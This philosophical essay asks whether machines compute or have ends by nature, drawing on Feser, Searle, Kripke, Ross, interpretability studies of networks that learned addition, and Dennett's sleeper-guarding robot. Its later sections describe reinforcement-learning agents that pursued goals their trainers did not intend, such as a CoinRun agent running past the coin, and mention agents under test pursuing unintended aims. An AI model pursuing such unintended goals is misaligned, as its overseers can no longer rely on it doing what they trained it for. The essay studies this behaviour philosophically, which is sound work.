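Feser presented his paper on Searle at a 2014 symposium in Berkeley, where Searle also spoke, and published it in *Nova et Vetera* two years later. Feser (2016), in *Aristotle, Searle, and computation in Nova et Vetera*, sets out to resolve a conflict between two views he holds. He thinks Searle's objection has defeated every reply from *naturalists*, by whom he means philosophers who hold that nature contains nothing like Aristotle's forms and ends. He also thinks biologists and physicists are describing what Daniel Dennett called "real patterns" when they describe nature in terms of information and programs. If both views are right, computation seems to exist in nature but also cannot exist there.

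Feser resolves the conflict by rejecting an assumption he thinks Searle shares with his critics. Since Galileo and Descartes, he says, scientists have followed a "mechanical" conception of nature that leaves out formal causes (what makes a thing the kind of thing it is) and final causes (the ends it tends towards). Searle's argument has no answer on that conception, but anyone who restores the two kinds of cause can answer it.

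The reason is that computational notions already include the idea of an end. Feser points out in an earlier post, *Computers, minds, and Aristotle*, that an algorithm leads to a result and that information is about something. In the 2016 paper, as quoted on a critic's page, *Notes on Feser's "From Aristotle..."*, he applies the programmer's distinction between bugs and features to nature. To illustrate, suppose an enzyme that copies DNA puts in the wrong unit. The wrong unit bonds by the same chemical laws as the right one, so it is a copying error only if something sets a standard for the copy. With a laptop, the programmer sets the standard. If cells tend by nature towards accurate copies, then the cell's own end sets it, and no observer is needed.

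The critic replies that no such end is necessary. On this view, a machine's physical structure is both necessary and sufficient for it to compute, so a person who traced all the wiring could find out which operation it performs. Saul Kripke raised the further question of whether the wiring determines even that, using a variant of addition called quaddition. Feser reads Searle as holding that the structure is necessary but not sufficient. The gate with two descriptions somewhat favours Feser, since tracing its wires would not reveal which voltage represents 1.

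The critic also claims that logic gates are "goal oriented" because they take several inputs and produce one output. A Thomist cannot dismiss this claim quickly, even though it sounds like a mistake about goals. In the comments under the earlier post, Feser says that ice has a natural tendency to cool the air around it, and that this cooling is a final cause even though it serves no purpose. A piece of treated silicon that passes current when someone applies a voltage has a natural tendency in the same sense. If such tendencies are enough for computation to be part of physics, as Feser reportedly affirms in *Aristotle's Revenge*, then there should be computation in a laptop too, since a laptop is as physical as anything else.

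Feser's principles suggest the reply that the silicon may well compute something by nature, but not the payroll. Its tendencies concern charges and currents, and people make a certain pattern of charges count as somebody's wages. This reply is reasonable, but it narrows the premise from the claim that no machine computes anything by nature to the claim that what a machine computes *as the machine it is* depends on people. The narrower claim allows that the machine's materials may compute something by nature.

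### Whether the computation premise depends on the form premise

Searle denies that laptops compute by nature because he thinks nothing does, except people who consciously follow rules. Feser thinks that a cell might run a program by nature, so he needs a different reason, one that applies to laptops but not to cells.

Feser's writings contrast organisms with artifacts. According to *God is an Artificer*, Gaine's published reply to Feser's 2016 paper, Feser insists on this contrast in that paper, and in 2023 he applied it to computers. On this view, a cell can compute by nature because it has a substantial form and natural ends, while a laptop cannot because it has neither. Feser's computation premise therefore depends on his form premise. If someone doubts that a laptop is a mere arrangement of parts, Feser gives them no separate reason to think that its computing depends on observers.

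Feser's argument also risks circularity. On his account, whether a thing computes by nature depends on whether it has the right natural ends. To establish that a laptop's computing is observer-relative, he must first establish that the laptop has no such ends, which is what the premise of observer-relativity was supposed to help prove.

A Thomist could avoid the circle by applying Searle's argument to cells as well as laptops and concluding that neither computes by nature. Some Thomists may be content with that, but they would have to give up Feser's attempt to find Aristotelian ends in the language of modern biology. They would also be relying on an argument that Feser thinks is unanswerable only for people who accept the mechanical conception of nature, which Thomists reject.

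Or he could rely on the example of the gate. Whatever forms there are, nothing in the gate makes 7 volts stand for 1 instead of 0, and nothing in a payroll computer makes its stored numbers stand for pounds. This gives him a fairly modest premise about what a machine's states stand for, which does not depend on the doctrine of forms.

### From assigned symbols to no ends

Even if what a machine computes is always relative to an observer, it does not follow that the machine has no ends.

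The brain is the clearest counterexample. Searle concludes that the brain does no information processing as far as its own operations are concerned, and that we assign any computation we find in it. He did not conclude that people have no purposes. The same distinction applies to a vine, which has no mind. A botanist could label the vine's states "on" and "off" and treat it as a slow switch that responds to light. It would be a switch only relative to the botanist, but it would grow towards the light however anyone labelled it.

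The mistake is easy to make because Feser's own argument uses a similar conditional. A reader who outlined the 2016 paper in the comments under his 2017 post took it to argue, roughly, that if nature had no ends then nothing in nature would compute, that there is good evidence that something does, and therefore that nature has ends. That argument is valid. The argument about machines would have to infer "this laptop has no natural ends" from "whatever computes by nature has natural ends" and "this laptop does not compute by nature". That inference is invalid, just as it would be invalid to infer that a cat is not a mammal because all dogs are mammals and a cat is not a dog. Something might have natural ends without computing by nature.

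Searle gives another reason for caution. He contrasts computers with thermostats and carburettors, which we classify by their physical effects. A carburettor has to mix air with fuel, so nobody could build one out of pigeons. Many machines that contain computers also have physical effects. A robot vacuum cleaner rolls back to its dock whether or not anyone interprets its circuits. So pointing out that the robot's map is a matter of convention does not answer the claim that reaching the dock is the robot's own end.

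A Thomist will say that reaching the dock is an end the engineers imposed, and he may be right. When a commenter on the earlier post objected that a modern phone serves too many purposes to have a single final cause, Feser replied that phones and other artifacts have only the final causes we assign to them, because they are not genuine substances. This answer would apply to the robot's driving as well as its map. It relies entirely on the form premise, not on the observer-relativity of computation.

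Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind leaves a similar gap open in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). He argues that computation requires a "mapmaker", an experiencing agent who divides a continuous physical process into a finite set of meaningful states. He infers that running a program could never make a machine conscious, but he allows that the machine's physical constitution might. The same distinction applies to ends. Showing that a program depends on an observer doesn't show that the machine running it lacks ends, because the machine is also a physical thing with effects of its own.

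The computation premise does rule out some ends. A chess computer changes the voltages that control its display, and the resulting pattern of light counts as checkmate because people have agreed on the rules of chess and on what the picture of a king looks like. If an end must belong to a thing because of what it is, it is hard to see how checkmate, under that description, could be the natural end of a piece of silicon. The same goes for calculating correct wages and producing grammatical French. Someone who credits a machine with ends of its own would do better to look for them in what it physically brings about, such as keeping its battery charged.

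## Kripke's adding machine and what fixes the function a machine computes

A gate's wiring does not show which voltage stands for 1. Even if people agree on what a machine's symbols stand for, they can still ask which function of the numbers it computes. The American philosopher Saul Kripke raised this question in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He mainly wanted to know what makes it true that a person means addition by "plus", but his argument applies equally well to calculators. A Thomist can use it to argue that a machine's only standard of success is the one people give it.

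### Addition and quaddition

Kripke invented a function called *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

So 20 quus 30 is 50, the same as the sum. But 68 + 57 is 125, while 68 quus 57 is 5.

Suppose the owner of a calculator has only ever entered numbers below 57. Every answer so far fits both addition and quaddition. Trying larger numbers would rule out this version of quaddition, but there would always be another version that departs from addition only at numbers larger than any the calculator has handled.

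Now the owner enters 68 + 57 and the calculator shows 5. Kripke argues that an output counts as a malfunction only relative to the program the machine is supposed to be running, which is what is in question here. The owner will naturally think the calculator is broken, but that assumes it is for adding. If it is for quadding, 5 is right and 125 would have been the fault.

She could ask the designer. Kripke thought this would only raise the same problem again, because a sceptic can also ask what the designer meant by "add". He later developed this point about machines into an argument against functionalism, mostly in unpublished lectures. Feser (2012) explains in a blog post that the argument is little known and that the best guide to it is an article by the philosopher Jeff Buechner.

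The physicist Robert Oerter objected to treating people and machines differently here. In an example reported by Feser (2013), he argued that if the physical facts about a calculator don't make it an adder, the physical facts about Hilda, a woman who can add, don't make her one either. Feser's side replies that Hilda certainly does add, so there must be more to her than the physical facts, which is the argument for the immateriality of thought. The argument about a machine's ends requires only that Hilda mean addition when she designs a calculator, not any particular explanation of how she does so.

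### From outputs to all the physical facts

James Ross, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992) that the physical facts about a machine, including those beyond its outputs, do not settle which function it computes. He imagined a function that gives x + y for the first 10^40 years and x + y + 1 after that. No machine will last long enough for us to tell whether it was computing this function or addition. Ross compared the problem to drawing a curve through a set of points, since other curves will always pass through the same points.

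Ross thought that a physical process stays indeterminate between such functions no matter how precisely we describe its inner workings. Kripke took the example to suggest that there is no fact about which function a machine computes, but Ross drew the firmer conclusion that the machine definitely does not add. He wrote that it "adds the way puppets walk." For Ross, adding means doing something that would yield the right sum for any pair of numbers, and a process that fits a rival function equally well is not doing that.

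Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, extends the claim to everything outside the machine. Brian Leftow had suggested that a brain and its surroundings together might fix what the brain alone does not. Feser replies that we can treat the surroundings as extra parts of a bigger machine, which might be a working adder or a faulty quadder that happens to have given the sum. This would be so even if the bigger machine included the whole physical universe.

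Ross and Feser both argue that human thought is not a physical process. The only part of their argument that bears on whether machines have natural ends is the claim that no physical fact settles which of a machine's answers are right. Calculators do give wrong answers, so if that claim is true, the standard for a right answer must come from the people who make and use them.

### What the wiring settles

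An obvious response is to examine the calculator's mechanism. *More on the Ross/Feser argument* (2013), a blog post, objects that Ross treats the machine as a black box and never considers how it is built. This is slightly unfair, because Ross does mention inner mechanisms, but nearly all his examples concern outputs. He gives little reason to think that a full description of the mechanism would leave the same doubt about which function the machine computes.

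It often would not. A machine that quadds has to treat large numbers differently, so an ordinary electronic one would need circuits that compare each number with 57 and replace the sum with 5. An engineer who finds only a plain adding circuit knows that it will not show 5 for 68 + 57 as long as its parts keep working as they do now. She can also rule out Ross's function, because the machine has no clock that could make it switch after 10^40 years. Ross could say that the laws of physics might change by then, but that doubt applies to all predictions, including predictions about how vines grow.

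A reader who commented on Feser's 2017 announcement argued more generally that someone who knew the laws of physics and every voltage in a computer's memory could predict its output for any input. The reader distinguished the program a computer is running from the program somebody meant it to run, and suspected that Ross treats the two as the same in his argument.

This distinction answers about half of the argument. The physical facts can settle which procedure a machine follows, but not which results are correct. Suppose the engineer finds a circuit that compares numbers with 57. She now knows why the calculator shows 5, but she can't tell from the circuit whether it is a design error, a practical joke or exactly what a customer ordered. Even *Notes on Feser's "From Aristotle..."*, which insists that "the programming is the wiring", accepts that something counts as a bug or a feature only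 once somebody has a view of what the machine should be doing.

Some philosophers would try to derive the standard from the machine's *dispositions*, meaning what it would do in circumstances that may never arise. On this view, a calculator adds if it would give the sum for any numbers, including ones nobody has entered. David Chalmers used a similar requirement to show that a wall does not run a word processor. The view also answers Ross's examples of functions that agree on every actual output, since those functions may still differ on inputs the machine never received.

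Kripke had two replies. The first is that a machine's dispositions are limited. A calculator with an eight-digit display is disposed to show an error message for 99,999,999 + 1, rather than the sum. Anyone who says that it is really an adder that has run out of room has already decided what it ought to do.

The second reply is that broken machines have dispositions too. If a damaged circuit makes a calculator show 5 whenever either number is 57 or more, the calculator is disposed to quadd. If its dispositions fix its function, it is quadding correctly, and by the same reasoning no machine could malfunction.

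A defender of dispositions might say that only the dispositions of a machine in working order determine which function it computes. But he then has to explain what working order is without mentioning the designer. He could compare the calculator with others of the same model, but a factory can put the same defect into a whole batch, and then the typical calculator is faulty. Dispositions are therefore a poor guide to what a machine is supposed to do, even though they are useful for predicting what it will do.

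### Dillard's criticism

The philosopher Peter Dillard criticised Ross in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011). According to Feser, Dillard used logic gates as one example. He thought that AND gates and OR gates differ determinately, so some physical things do realise one function and not another. Feser answers that the circuit's physical properties cannot show whether it is a sound AND gate or a faulty gate of some other kind, because that depends on what the designer intended.

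Several philosophers who have no stake in Thomism also doubt that a gate's physics determines which function it computes. Fresco and Miłkowski, in *Mechanistic computational individuation without biting the bullet*, give the example of an AND gate that people can equally well use to compute OR. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, in *The indeterminacy of computation*, conclude that a physical system's behavior does not determine which function it computes, except in special cases. Their main concern is neuroscientists who explain a group of neurons by saying that it computes a particular function.

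Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, separates two sources of the problem. One is the choice of what a physical state stands for, as when 7 volts can stand for either 1 or 0. The other is the choice of which physical states to count as the same. For example, a gate's inputs and output might each be low, medium or high. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If only high counts as 1, the gate computes AND. If medium and high both count as 1, it computes OR. High stands for 1 and low for 0 in both cases, and the gate works perfectly, so this indeterminacy doesn't come from faults or untested inputs.

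Dillard also objected that Ross had shown only that we can't *know* from the physical evidence which function someone is computing, and that there might still be a physical fact about it. Feser replies that Kripke and Ross both deny this, and that Kripke says even an omniscient God could not find the answer in the facts about a person's past behaviour and sensations. For machines, each side seems to be partly right. There is a fact about which procedure a calculator follows, and engineers can often discover it. But the purpose the calculator serves is not a property of the silicon, so better instruments could not detect it.

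#### Cells that copy their chromosomes

After Feser defended Ross, Dillard (2014) gave a biological example in *Ross revisited*. In mitosis, a cell divides into two cells that each have a copy of its chromosomes. Dillard invented "schmitosis", which is like mitosis for an enormous number of divisions and then produces entirely different chromosomes. However many times cells have divided normally, their behaviour fits both descriptions. Yet it is a fact that they undergo mitosis, and nobody thinks this makes mitosis immaterial.

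Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, accepts this, at least for the sake of argument. Aristotelians already credit entirely material things, such as dogs and trees, with irreducible powers. He thinks Dillard has confused being irreducible with being determinate in meaning. Ross's argument is about thoughts, which mean something, unlike a dividing cell.

This reply may save the argument about thought, but it makes the argument about machines harder to defend. For Thomists, a cell that scrambles its chromosomes has really gone wrong, just as a failing heart has. So even if a calculator's wiring doesn't contain its standard of correct operation, that standard need not come from people, because the calculator might have one in whatever way a cell does.

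In his reply about logic gates, Feser answers that a computer is an artifact and so has only imposed functions. But this answer relies on the form premise again. Kripke's example shows that a list of a machine's parts and their behaviour leaves out what the machine is for, but it does not rule out that the machine has a purpose of its own.

#### Matches and dogs

Dillard's other objection concerned Ross's Aristotelian view of causes, on which a match tends by nature towards flame. Dillard asked how that could be true if no physical process is determinate.

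Feser replies that a thing can be directed at something without being directed at it precisely. A vague word, for example, points towards a range of meanings rather than exactly one. He also borrows Hilary Putnam's example of a dog that is just as satisfied with vegetable protein that looks, smells and tastes exactly like meat, and may be just as well nourished by it. Nothing in the dog's brain settles whether its inner state represents meat in particular or anything with that taste and smell. Feser thinks this shows that the dog has no concept of meat, but not that it has no natural ends.

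The reply is good, but it limits what Kripke's example can prove about machines. If matches and dogs have natural ends even though no exact function describes what they are directed at, then a calculator could also have ends without realising addition exactly. At most, the example would show that adding is not one of them. Ross's own examples suggest the same limit. He accepted that benzene rings and carbon crystals are real structures in nature, and said that they are not "pure functions" like addition because a description of them has to mention the matter they are made of. Keeping a battery charged is not a pure function either, so Kripke's example would not rule it out as a machine's end.

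### Addition inside neural networks

The procedure is fairly easy to read from a circuit that an engineer designed. Neural networks are a better test because their procedures come from training rather than from a designer. Researchers have nevertheless worked out how some networks add.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned addition *modulo* 113. In this arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, like the hours on a clock. So 68 + 57 is 12, because 125 is 12 more than 113.

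The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. After about 1,400 passes through these examples, it had memorised them but did badly on the other pairs. At around 10,000 passes, its answers to the other pairs improved sharply. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

By examining the weights and internal activity, Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network treats numbers as positions on circles. It represents each number by the sine and cosine of an angle, and combines the angles for the two numbers by using standard trigonometric identities such as this one:

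cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

The network then scores every possible answer. For numbers *a* and *b*, the score that a candidate answer *c* gets from one circle is proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where *k* is a whole number that sets how far round the circle each step goes. For 68 + 57, the answer 12 makes the part in brackets equal to 113, and the cosine has its highest value, 1. With *k* = 1, the wrong answer 13 would score about 0.998, which is almost as good. The network avoids near-ties by using several circles with steps of different sizes (five in the main example) and adding up the scores. When the researchers removed the activity belonging to these circles, the network could no longer do the task. When they removed the rest, it still could.

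These results count against the claim that no physical facts distinguish one function from another. The memorising network and the later one gave the same answers to the training examples, as an adder and a quadder do with small numbers. But their internal activity differed, and measurements of it showed the general procedure forming before the answers to new pairs improved.

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks solve the same kind of problem by averaging the two positions on the circle instead of adding the angles. These networks then work out the answer from the point in between. The signal is weak when the positions are nearly opposite, because their average lies close to the centre, so these networks also need several circles. Fairly small changes to a network's design or training could determine which method it learned, and some networks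 used more than one at once. Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that these methods are versions of one more abstract method. So the number of procedures depends partly on how detailed the description is, although each description still has to fit what happens inside the network.

Language models learn arithmetic without being built for it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One set of internal features approximated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. The tracing method relies on a simplified copy of the model and misses some of the computation, but it is better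 evidence about the procedure than the model's own explanation.

Ross could accept all these findings as discoveries about how the networks simulate addition. He held that people add numbers, while machines only process signals that represent them. For the argument about ends, a more useful reply is that none of the studies found a standard of correctness inside a network. For Nanda's network, 12 is the right answer to 68 + 57 because the researchers wanted addition modulo 113. If a shopkeeper put the same network in a till, 12 would be the wrong total for two items costing £68 and £57, though nothing inside the network would have changed.

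The training examples do not fully settle which answers are correct either. They covered 30 per cent of the pairs, and countless functions agree with addition on those pairs and differ on the others. While the network was still only memorising the examples, its answers to the other pairs were wrong because the researchers were testing for addition.

A language model's answer can be both right and wrong. Suppose a user gives a model the start of a story in which a boy who always forgets to carry works out 36 + 59, and the model continues with "85". That is the wrong sum but the right continuation of the story. Even if researchers traced every step that led to "85", they couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake without knowing what the user wanted.

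## A game-playing agent that learned a goal nobody gave it

According to the Thomist argument, any end a machine serves comes from its makers or users. This is easy to believe about a calculator, which people make and use to do sums, but harder to believe about a program that reliably heads somewhere its makers did not want it to go.

Researchers have produced such programs by *reinforcement learning*. The program tries actions, a scoring rule gives some results a number called a reward, and training adjusts the program's weights so that it takes rewarded actions more often. Researchers call the program an *agent*, but this technical term does not settle whether the program has ends of its own.

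### The coin and the end wall

CoinRun is a simple video game in the style of *Sonic*. Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test how well agents handle unfamiliar levels. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level, a coin lies at the far right, and hitting an obstacle kills the character. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin.

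Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play a version of the game from pixels. The levels varied too much for the network to succeed by memorising a few routes, but the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

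Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. In new conditions, an agent keeps its abilities but behaves as though it had a different goal from the one its trainers rewarded. An agent that fell into the first pit would have lost its abilities instead.

The scoring rule rewarded the coin, exactly as the researchers intended. But while the coin stayed at the right-hand end, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, just as addition and quaddition give the same answers for small numbers. The network learned whichever was easier for it to learn.

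The agent might have learned "go to the end wall" rather than "go right", since both fit most of the evidence. To test this, the researchers let the character pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. Another component, the *critic*, estimates how much reward lies ahead, and training uses its estimates to adjust the component that chooses actions. The critic had learned something different from "go right", but it hadn't learned the researchers' goal either. Its estimates were highest when the character stood just to the left of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

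In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests but earned rewards only for opening the chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of a game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

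### Later experiments

An agent that heads for the end of a level will touch some coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the altered levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training largely removes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made a great difference. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level could learn to collect them anywhere. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning in the altered levels without any information about rewards, and that turned back for a coin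 where the standard agent got stuck.

Trainers therefore have a good deal of influence over where an agent heads, but that does not mean they gave the CoinRun agent the goal of going right. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), for example, reports measuring how well its agents achieved an unintended "proxy" goal but never using that goal in training.

The problem also occurs outside games. In July 2026, AI agents under test pursued aims their developers had not intended, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

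### A statistical test for goals

Langosco and colleagues needed a way to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that was merely behaving oddly. They compare two explanations of the path an agent takes. On one explanation, the path is what we would expect from something trying to earn a reward *R*. On the other, the path comes from a "device", meaning some fixed rule *d* for choosing actions that need not aim at anything. Since nobody knows in advance which reward or rule is the right one, each explanation averages over many candidates:

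P(path, if an agent) = the sum over all *R* of P(path given *R*) × P(*R*)

P(path, if a device) = the sum over all *d* of P(path given *d*) × P(*d*)

The researchers call the behaviour goal misgeneralisation if the path earns little of the intended reward and is, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. They tested the definition in a small grid where they could calculate both probabilities. A path that led to where the goal had been during training was several million times more probable under the agent explanation. Another path came from a program that had memorised a single route and got lost when it started elsewhere. That path was more probable under the device explanation.

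The definition does not specify what counts as low reward, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, and Langosco and colleagues admit that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

A Thomist can still accept the results, because the test only compares how well two descriptions predict a path. A marble released anywhere in a bowl settles at the bottom, and it might well pass the same test with "reach the lowest point" as its goal. Langosco and colleagues write in their definition of goal misgeneralisation that the agent "appears to optimize" a different reward, although elsewhere they say outright that it pursues the wrong goal.

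### Whose end going right could be

Koons, in *Design and Teleology*, gives the usual Thomist account of what a machine is for. A dishwasher's end, washing dishes, depends on the intentions of its designer and user. But the end of a human action belongs to the action itself. Someone who walks to the shop to buy milk already has the purpose that explains the walk.

A user can give a machine an end that its designer never considered. A dishwasher is temporarily a cooker if its owner steams a salmon in it. Daniel Dennett describes a similar case in his essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality". A vending machine built to accept American quarters goes to Panama, where quarter-balboa coins have the same size, weight and metal. If a local soft-drink company chose the machine because it accepts those coins, then its purpose is now to accept them, and an American quarter is equivalent to a fake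 coin, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

Someone could adopt the CoinRun agent in the same way, perhaps to check that new levels have a clear route from left to right. Going right would then be an imposed end. But nobody had adopted it for that purpose when it first ran past a coin. The researchers who moved the coin may have hoped it would do this, but it would have gone right regardless.

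A Thomist could say instead that the agent's end is still the one its developers intended, collecting the coin, so an agent that misses the coin is defective. He would treat a calculator that shows 5 for 68 + 57 the same way. This view correctly classifies the result as a failure, but it doesn't explain why the agent is so good at reaching the end of the level. He could reply that a machine can fail in a very orderly way. For example, a navigation app that has learned a commuter's habits might give her an efficient route to the office on a public holiday, when she doesn't want to go there.

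Perhaps training itself can fix an end. In correspondence that Dennett quotes, the philosopher Fred Dretske makes a similar claim about meaning, that an artifact could not have meaning of its own when it was first made but could acquire it by learning. Jerry Fodor objected that there is no sharp line between the period when a creature is learning what a signal means and the period when it can get the meaning wrong. This objection has less force in the case of the CoinRun agent, because its training stopped before the test. But Dretske's proposal has a different problem here, because the coin and the right-hand end always went together in training, so the history of rewards gives no reason to say that one of them was the goal.

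It is also unclear whether a Thomist could call an end fixed by training an imposed end, since nobody directed the agent towards it. He might compare it to a slip of the pen. If a shopkeeper means to write "now open" but writes "not open", his words mean that the shop is closed. He did not intend that meaning, but it still comes from people, because they established the conventions of English. No similar convention makes a set of weights stand for "go right", so the comparison shows only that something can have a human source without anyone intending it.

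### Behaviour that only looks directed

A simpler answer is that going right is not an end at all. Feser provides the materials for this answer in his 2023 comparison of physical objects with meaning. Substances, artifacts and aggregates correspond to what Searle calls *intrinsic*, *derived* and *as-if* intentionality, the last of which is only a convenient fiction:

| Physical object | Intentionality | Directedness | Examples |
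|---|---|---|---|
| Natural substance | Intrinsic | Built in | A climbing vine; the thought that it will rain |
| Artifact | Derived | Borrowed from a mind | A hammock; the sentence "It will rain" |
| Aggregate | As-if | Only apparent | A tangle of fibre that holds back water; clouds that "mean" rain |

On this view, the CoinRun agent is an artifact whose imposed end is the coin, and its tendency to go right is like the tangle's tendency to hold back water. An object can have an imposed end and also produce effects that only look purposeful. A ladder is for climbing, but one that has fallen across a stream may work like a dam. This is probably the best answer for a Thomist. If going right is not an end at all, it can't be an end that lacks a human source, so it doesn't refute his conclusion.

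But the tangle holds back water just by lying there, whereas the agent gets past obstacles it has never met before. A Thomist can say that people set up the training to produce this flexibility, so it comes from them even if the destination was an accident. That seems right about CoinRun. But if he can give the same answer about any machine, then no behaviour, however persistent or ingenious, could show that a machine had an end of its own. He would accept this, because he thinks whether a machine has its own end depends on what kind of thing it is. But then experiments like this one cannot support his view either.

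Feser's other example of as-if intentionality is water that "wants" to get to the bottom of a hill. Thomists hold that water does tend downhill by nature, so on their view a thing can have a real end without having a real desire. A Thomist therefore cannot dismiss the CoinRun agent just because it does not want to go right, and must rely again on the form premise.

### Augros on originating goals

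*Our Coming AI Dominion* reports Augros's claim that machines cannot originate goals. If this means that a machine only heads for goals that somebody chose for it, the CoinRun agent is a counterexample. The blogger's own claim that a machine will avoid fire only if the drive is part of its programming has a similar problem. CoinRun agents learn to avoid obstacles because a character that dies cannot reach the coin, although nobody rewards them for avoiding obstacles. One could describe training as a kind of programming, but then programming includes results that no programmer chose.

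Augros probably means something weaker. In his interview with the National Catholic Register, he says that human intelligence is built into AI systems through the data people train them on and the way people design them. He also lists "AI itself getting out of control" as a danger separate from people using AI for bad purposes. So he can accept that a machine might do what nobody wanted and still say that even an unintended goal exists only because of human work.

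That claim is about where a goal came from, which does not settle whose goal it is now. A girl may take up the violin because her parents insist and later play for her own enjoyment. Playing well is then her own goal, although it began as theirs. A vine did not originate its tendency to seek water either. (Thomists add that its ends ultimately come from God.)

An article in Public Discourse on Aquinas describes animals as self-movers with purposes of their own, and says that intelligent creatures can also understand their purposes in general and order their pursuits accordingly. If originating a goal means choosing it with this kind of understanding, dogs have goals without originating them. A machine's inability to originate goals would therefore not show that it has none.

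### The robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett's essay describes a much more ambitious machine than the CoinRun agent. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs protection and energy for more than 400 years. You could build the capsule into a fixed installation with a good supply of water and sunlight, but it couldn't move if somebody decided to put a freeway there. So you build a giant robot around the capsule.

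You will be asleep, so the robot has to find energy and avoid danger on its own. If other people have had the same idea, their robots will compete with yours for supplies, so yours must be able to calculate when an alliance is worthwhile. It will form lesser goals as circumstances change, some of which may take a century to achieve. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon its mission and leave you unprotected.

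On the view Dennett is attacking, all the robot's aims still derive from yours. He replies that the same reasoning applies to us. The biologist Richard Dawkins described living bodies as survival machines for their genes. Dennett argues that if a robot that exists to preserve a sleeper has only derived aims, then so do human beings, who exist because natural selection preserved their genes. In *Postscript, 1994* (Dennett, 1994), he recalls his astonishment that philosophers dismissed this suggestion as too radical, since the biology behind it was not controversial.

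Dennett recognises the difficulty that genes have aims only in the as-if sense, so our real purposes would come from metaphorical ones. He answers that natural selection can favour a feature for a particular reason even though nothing represents that reason. Hearts, for example, spread because they pump blood, not because of the rhythm they make. He also accepts that when the evidence supports two interpretations of an organ's function equally well, there is no deeper fact about which is correct. He thinks the same is true of what our thoughts mean.

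The argument is conditional. It proves only that people and the robot are in the same position, not that the robot has purposes of its own. A Thomist therefore has to find a difference between them that does not depend on the robot's limited abilities.

### Feser's reply and the appeal to natural selection

Feser replies to the essay's conclusion about meaning and function without discussing the robot. He agrees with Dennett that natural functions and meanings are either both real or both unreal, but he holds that they are real because he thinks that biology cannot do without functions and that thought is not physical.

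His account of derived intentionality suggests a more direct reply. He says derived intentionality exists only because there is intrinsic intentionality to derive it from. The sleeper has purposes to give a robot, but genes have none, so we cannot have derived our purposes from them in the same way. This is a good objection to the analogy, but Dennett can respond by denying that anything, including the sleeper, has intrinsic intentionality. Feser thinks that position is incoherent, and one reason to agree is that anyone who argues for it seems to mean something definite by the argument.

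A purpose may be real without coming from another purpose. *Belated Response to Ed Feser*, a 2014 blog post, argues that natural selection has no purposes but can still produce features that exist because of what they do. Even if a mechanic could explain a fuel injection system molecule by molecule, its purpose would still be real.

Koons objects that this account of purpose is circular. Natural selection requires reproduction, and an organism reproduces by making another member of its biological kind, not an exact physical copy. Since he thinks functions define biological kinds, explaining functions by selection already assumes them. To show that copying is not enough for reproduction, he imagines a billionaire who fills barrels with copies of his genome and launches them into space, and whom nobody would describe as having trillions of descendants.

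The barrels show that copying DNA is not enough for having children. But a defender of natural selection could say that molecules first made rough copies of themselves, which seems to require only chemistry, and that functions appeared later. Feser has also argued that selection cannot explain reproduction, and *There Is No Paradox of Evolution* (2025) replies that he has not made his case.

Koons also objects that if a feature has a function only because it helped earlier generations survive, it has no function in the first animal that has it. On a theory that explains consciousness by such functions, the first animal with the right kind of brain would not be conscious, although its offspring with the same kind of brain would be.

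Anyone who thinks that natural selection can create real purposes will find it harder to dismiss the CoinRun agent, since training, like selection, preserves changes because of their results. Langosco and colleagues make this comparison, noting that evolution favoured people who left descendants but that people tend to care more about food and love. If a process without purposes could give human beings ends other than reproduction, perhaps training could give an agent an end other than its trainers' goal. Thomists avoid this conclusion because they do not think natural ends come from selection.

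### What would be good for the machine

A person who eats because she likes food is usually better off for eating. The CoinRun agent doesn't benefit in this way from going right. Even when the character "dies", the same network plays the next level. The reward is only a number that the training program uses to adjust the weights, so it isn't like food either.

This difference from people shows that reaching the right-hand wall is not an end of the kind living things have. It can't prove that the agent has no natural end, since Thomists think even water has natural ends.

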